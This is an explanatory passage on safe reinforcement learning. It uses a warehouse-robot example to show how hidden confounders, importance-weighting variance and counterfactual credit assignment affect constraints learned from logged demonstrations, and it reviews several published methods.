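An agent may also reach states the experts never visited. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that multiplying step scores is too harsh on unfamiliar runs, because a single doubtful step can cause the whole run to be classed as unsafe. Their method, SafeQIL, penalises unfamiliar states and aims to keep their value below that of the closest demonstrated state. Actions that lead back to familiar states still earn credit, so the agent can learn to recover. SafeQIL isn't an offline method, because it trains on new runs as well as demonstrations.

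### Imperfect experts and lucky ones

If one of the 50 experts who take the long way took the shortcut instead, forbidding the shortcut would give the whole set of demonstrations a likelihood of zero. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. But the expert who took the shortcut may not have made a mistake, because with a collision budget of 5%, the best policy is to take the braked shortcut one time in six. Liu and Zhu's model can represent this policy because it uses finite costs, unlike a method that can only allow or forbid an action.

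Safe endings are also weak evidence of safe choices. If the warehouse log's 21 safe shortcut runs without braking are treated as expert demonstrations, the learner can't forbid taking the shortcut without braking. Burnwal and colleagues give OSIL known bad runs, which provide some of the missing evidence.

The original likelihood formula also gives a run more probability if it has a high reward, even when that reward came from luck. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses a version based on causal entropy, which models the expert's choices separately from chance. The method also estimates how much risk the expert tolerates.

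### Using the constraint somewhere else

A learned constraint is most useful if it still works when the job changes. Suppose the experts always choose the best permitted route. A ban on the shortcut and a penalty of 1.5 for taking it would both explain why they give up the shortcut's reward of 1. If the shortcut's reward rises to 2 in a new job, only the ban still stops the robot. The survey uses a similar example to show why one might learn a constraint instead of putting everything into the reward. Learning a corrected reward is simpler, but in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find a trade-off between that simplicity and how well the result generalises.

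*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization* (2023) splits the reward into a task-specific part and a constraint part, so that the constraint can be reused. In 6,000 simulated environments involving carrying a tray, wiping and following a wall, this method succeeded more often in new situations than methods that learned only a constraint or only a reward.

A change in the robot or its surroundings is harder to handle. If the robot had better brakes, the shortcut might be safe and the ban would waste reward. A rule that allows the shortcut as long as the robot brakes could be too lenient if the brakes were worse. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, by Xu and Liu, addresses such differences by training against an opponent that disturbs the environment. This makes the constraint more robust to the kinds of disturbance the opponent can produce,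 but the designers still have to decide how large those disturbances should be.

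## When a learned precursor is not a cause

In the warehouse log, collisions were more common on the shortcut than on the long way, and shortcut trips with braking had fewer collisions than those without. The log could show exactly the same patterns even if neither the route nor braking affected collisions.

### The heavy load

Suppose some robots carry heavy loads, but nobody records which ones. A heavily loaded robot has a 50% chance of colliding, whichever route it takes and whether or not it brakes, and a lightly loaded robot never collides. Dispatchers usually send heavy loads by the shortcut to spare the motors, and heavily loaded robots seldom brake because the load might shift.

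| Choice | Runs | Heavy loads | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, braking | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| Shortcut, no braking | 40 | 38 | 19 | 47.5% |
| Long way | 50 | 4 | 2 | 4% |
| All runs | 100 | 44 | 22 | 22% |

The runs and collisions match the original log. The load is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. If the robot always took the long way, it would still carry a heavy load in 44% of runs and would collide in 22% of all runs, not the 4% seen in the log. Always braking on the shortcut would also give a collision rate of 22%. With a budget of 0.05, no policy is feasible, but a cost critic trained on the log would estimate that the long way is within budget. More runs by the same dispatchers would make the logged rates more precise, but they would still be misleading.

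RLSF and TraCeS train on new runs, which could reveal the mistake, but only through real collisions. The load isn't an input to their policies, so it can't influence their choices, and the new runs would show a collision rate of about 22% on both routes.

### What a log has to contain

If the log recorded the load, we could compare robots with similar loads. Heavily loaded robots collided in 20 of 40 runs by the shortcut and 2 of 4 by the long way. On the shortcut, they collided in 1 of 2 runs with braking and 19 of 38 without. All four rates are 50%, so neither the route nor braking makes a difference.

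To find the risk of always taking action $a$, each load $u$ has to count according to its share of all runs:

$$P(\text{collision}\mid\text{always }a)=\sum_u P(u)\,P(\text{collision}\mid a,u).$$

For either route, this is $0.44\times0.5+0.56\times0=22\%$. The raw rate for the shortcut instead uses the share of heavy loads among shortcut runs, which gives $0.8\times0.5=40\%$.

This calculation requires two conditions, which Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues state for sequences of decisions in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020). The first, sequential ignorability, means that the log records every factor that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The log can safely omit a dispatcher's coin toss, which affects only the choice, or a falling pallet, which affects only the outcome.

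The second condition is overlap, which means that in every recorded situation, the behaviour policy sometimes took each action the new policy would take there. If dispatchers had sent every heavy load by the shortcut, we could not learn how robots with heavy loads fare on the long way, even with the load recorded. Even in this log, the evidence comes from four runs, and two collisions in four runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%. Recording more detail makes the first condition more plausible but leaves fewer comparable runs, so the second is harder to meet.

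Sequential ignorability, unlike overlap, can't be checked in the log. Namkoong and colleagues argue that real decision-makers almost always violate it. Clinicians respond to how patients look and what they say, and much of this never enters the record. An emergency physician told the researchers that unrecorded conditions often influence the first decision about antibiotics. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. Unrecorded factors like these could also account for some of DeD's flags.

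### Reweighting old runs

Sun and Tang judged their sepsis policies by reweighting old records. This form of off-policy evaluation is called importance weighting. As *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) sets out, each recorded run gets the weight

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $H$ the number of decisions. The estimated cost is the average of each run's weight times its cost.

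For a robot that always takes the shortcut and brakes, each of the ten matching runs gets a weight of $(1/0.5)\times(1/0.2)=10$, and every other run gets 0. One matching run ended in a collision, so the estimate is $10/100=10\%$, but the true rate with the hidden load is 22%. The weights correct for how often the behaviour policy took each action, but not for the hidden information it used to choose them.

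Even without confounding, the weights become a problem in long runs. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time and the new policy chooses it 90% of the time. Each step then multiplies the average squared weight by

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.8}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.2}=1.0625 .$$

Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives an approximate effective sample size. The table shows the result for a log of 10,000 runs.

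| Decisions per run | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5,450 |
| 50 | 21 | 480 |
| 100 | 429 | 23 |
| 150 | 8,900 | 1 |

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by coin toss at each of $H$ decisions, and the new policy always picks one of them. Importance sampling then gives a run that matches the new policy a weight of $2^H$. With 20 decisions, the weight is about a million, and only about one run in a million matches. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can grow at the same rate as this weight. Weighted importance sampling, a common way to reduce the variation, can still need about $2^H$ runs before its estimate improves.

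Another remedy weights each cost only by the actions that came before it. This doesn't help with harm at the end of a run, because every action came before that harm. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that neither this remedy nor weighting by visit frequencies always reduces the variance in runs of limited length, and it gives conditions under which both do. These remedies address only the random error, so the bias from the hidden load would remain.

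### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Namkoong and colleagues ask how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence decisions before it could overturn a conclusion. They measure this influence by an odds ratio, $\Gamma$, which is 1 when the factor has no influence on the choice. In the log, the odds of taking the shortcut were 40 to 4 with a heavy load and 10 to 46 with a light one, so the load has an odds ratio of 46.

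For a given $\Gamma$, they calculate the best and worst results consistent with the log. Half of the robots took the shortcut and collided 40% of the time. The other half's odds of colliding there are unknown, but they can differ from the first half's by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. Averaging the two halves gives the range of possible collision risks for the shortcut. The table compares the routes, treating any later braking as a consequence of the choice.

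| Largest odds ratio $\Gamma$ | Risk of the shortcut | Risk of the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 4 | 27–56% | 2.5–9% |
| 16 | 22–66% | 2–22% |
| 46 | 21–68% | 2–35% |
| No limit | 20–70% | 2–52% |

The ranges meet at $\Gamma=16$. A hidden factor with less influence than that could not account for the whole difference between the routes, but the load has almost three times that influence. The true value of $\Gamma$ can't be determined from the log, so someone who knows how the dispatchers work has to judge which values are plausible. The ranges also don't include sampling error.

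Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on a sepsis simulator, comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Giving antibiotics was better, and the hidden factor had an odds ratio of 5. The ranges for the two policies did not overlap up to an assumed odds ratio of 5.6, slightly above the actual value, so the method could identify the better policy. A simpler bound that multiplies or divides the importance weights by $\Gamma$ could no longer distinguish the policies at $\Gamma = 1.75$.

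The method assumes that the hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known step. When it affects every decision, weak influences add up quickly. In an example from the paper, a run succeeds only if a hidden coin lands heads, whatever actions are taken. With an odds ratio of 2, the behaviour policy chooses action 1 about 59% of the time after heads and 41% after tails. Importance weighting estimates that always choosing action 1 succeeds 59% of the time with one decision and 97% with ten, but the true rate is 50%. The simulations also became difficult beyond about ten steps because overlap was poor.

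### When a hidden factor makes danger look safe

A confounder can also hide a real danger. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a corridor beside a pool of lava, where the wind sometimes pushes a moving agent in. The expert can feel the wind and moves only when it is safe. The log shows the expert going forward and reaching the goal, but doesn't record the wind. A learner that copies the expert without feeling the wind will sometimes end up in the lava.

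Their method, CauCRL, assumes the worst about outcomes missing from the log. It starts with the reasoning in the last row of the table above. Two of the 50 robots that took the long way collided, and anywhere from none to all of the 50 that took the shortcut might have collided on the long way. If all 100 had taken the long way, the collision rate would therefore have been between 2% and 52%. Ranges calculated this way always overlap for any two actions, so they can't establish which action is safer. CauCRL therefore also needs examples of bad endings, such as states in the lava, to predict what might happen when the expert would have waited. For continuous actions, it assumes that similar actions have similar results.

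In the corridor, CauCRL took a longer, safe route in every test and reached the goal 92% of the time. Standard methods, including one that imitated the expert, reached it less than 60% of the time. In a second maze, the shortcut crossed three patches of swamp, each with a 30% chance of trapping the agent. Three of the four standard methods took the shortcut and succeeded 35% of the time, about the chance of crossing all three patches without being trapped. CauCRL took the detour and succeeded every time.

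In the third task, a four-legged robot had to avoid falling rocks. CauCRL succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the standard version of the same method. But CauCRL also learned from extra runs in which the researchers made the robot cross when the demonstrator would have waited. Some of its advantage may come from these runs, which are close to an experiment.

Pessimism worked in these tasks because the longer route was safe. Pessimism would also make the warehouse robot choose the long way, because the worst case is 52% there and 70% on the shortcut. The robot would still collide in 22% of runs, and it would lose the shortcut's reward.

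### Looking for causes in the recorded variables

*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) tries to make reward redistribution itself causal. Its method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), splits each state and action into separate variables, such as the angle and speed of a joint. It learns a graph of which variables affect the next state and which affect the reward at each step. The agent sees only the total reward of a run, so GRD estimates step rewards that add up to that total. A penalty removes links that contribute little. Gelo and colleagues say that GRD could replace RUDDER in RCI.

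In tests on eight simulated robots, GRD earned more than methods that redistributed the total reward without a causal graph. One robot, Ant, had 111 state variables, most of them unused. Adding noise to the unused variables during testing made the other methods worse but did not affect GRD. This is good evidence that GRD can separate relevant recorded variables from irrelevant ones, at least when it can collect new runs, as it did in these tests.

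Zhang and colleagues also prove that the graph, the step rewards and the rules of motion can be identified from the data. The proof assumes that there are no unobserved confounders and that causal links produce statistical dependence. If the load is missing from the data, GRD would probably link braking to the collision, because no other recorded variable would explain the association. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not suit situations with confounders.

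The claim about step rewards is doubtful even when nothing is hidden. The warehouse robot could have a cost of 1 for colliding and 0 for everything else, or a cost of 0.5 for choosing either route, 0.5 for colliding and −0.5 for arriving safely. Both sets of costs give every run the same total. Adding a penalty on large weights gives the proof a single answer, but it doesn't show that the chosen costs are the true ones. As with RCI, the best policy is the same either way, so the ambiguity mainly matters to someone reading the costs as an explanation.

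### Replaying a run with a different action

Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened in the same run if the agent had acted differently. According to the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these methods first infer the random factors that affected a recorded run, then change an action and predict the new outcome. Because the random factors stay the same, any difference in the outcome comes from the action. This holds only if the method correctly models how actions and random factors produce outcomes.

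In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay a run in simulation, replacing some of its actions with those of a baseline policy. The replay reuses the recorded result while the state and action match the original, and otherwise draws a new one. An action's credit is its Shapley value, a term from game theory for the average change in the outcome when that action is also replaced, taken over all possible sets of other replaced actions.

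One of their tests checks whether a method can distinguish skill from luck. The first action in a 100-step run selects one of two branches. The final action decides the reward on the skill branch, and a coin toss decides it on the luck branch. The comparison included RUDDER, but only the new method gave more credit to the first action on the skill branch and none to the last action on the luck branch. It also learned the task most reliably when the researchers added noise to the rewards, though several older methods did as well or better without noise.

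The credit also depends on the baseline. In another test, an agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. All 13 steps got similar credit when the baseline was random behaviour, whereas the steps after the door got almost none when the baseline was a policy that could find its way but ignored walls.

The need for replays seriously limits learning from a log. A simulator trained on the warehouse log with the load left out would predict a 4% collision rate for the long way and wrongly identify the shortcut as a cause of collisions.

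Even unlimited trials might not show whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident. Suppose a heavily loaded robot collides on the shortcut. If its load would have caused the same accident on the long way, changing routes would not have prevented the collision. If each route has its own random obstacles, changing routes would have prevented it half the time. Both explanations imply the same collision rates for every policy. Li and colleagues adopt the second explanation by resampling random events after a changed action. They point out that this choice does not change which policy is best, but it can change whether a particular action is blamed for a particular accident.

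### Warnings and constraints

Fatemi and colleagues argue that clinicians should be advised against a treatment that is very likely to end badly, even when nobody knows which treatment is best. By that reasoning, it may seem unnecessary to establish a cause before acting on a danger sign.

This reasoning works well for an alarm. Suppose the warehouse raises an alarm whenever a robot on the shortcut fails to brake. In 100 runs, it would raise 40 alarms, and 19 of the 22 collisions would have an alarm two steps earlier. Someone who stopped and checked the robot each time would find a heavy load in 38 of the 40 cases. If stopping the robot prevents the collision, the alarm is useful even though braking has no effect. This is still a causal assumption, but it is about stopping the robot rather than about braking.

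An alarm also has to come in time. Fatemi and colleagues note that the states next to a dead-end may be the most important to flag, because they may offer the last chance to avoid failure. RCI's costs could be useful for alarms too, because an alarm doesn't have to identify the cause.

If the same warning sign is used as a constraint, so that the robot may not continue on the shortcut without braking, the robot will brake, but its load will be just as heavy and it will still collide in 22% of runs. The warning sign will also stop working. Failing to brake indicated a heavy load only because heavily loaded robots behaved differently from the others, so once every robot brakes, the alarm will never sound, even for heavily loaded robots.

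A constraint can even do harm. Suppose the loads are the same as before, but a heavily loaded robot has a 50% chance of colliding on the shortcut and a 75% chance on the long way, perhaps because the long way has a ramp. A robot that always took the shortcut would collide in 22% of runs, compared with 33% for one that always took the long way. But the log would show collision rates of 40% on the shortcut and 6% on the long way, so banning the shortcut would look like an obvious improvement.

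Forbidding an action makes sense if its replacement is safer in the same situations, whether or not the forbidden action caused earlier accidents. Leaving the robot parked meets this test, because a parked robot won't run into anything, whatever its load. A hospital has no equivalent option, because withholding a drug is also a treatment decision, and its risk has to be estimated from the same records.
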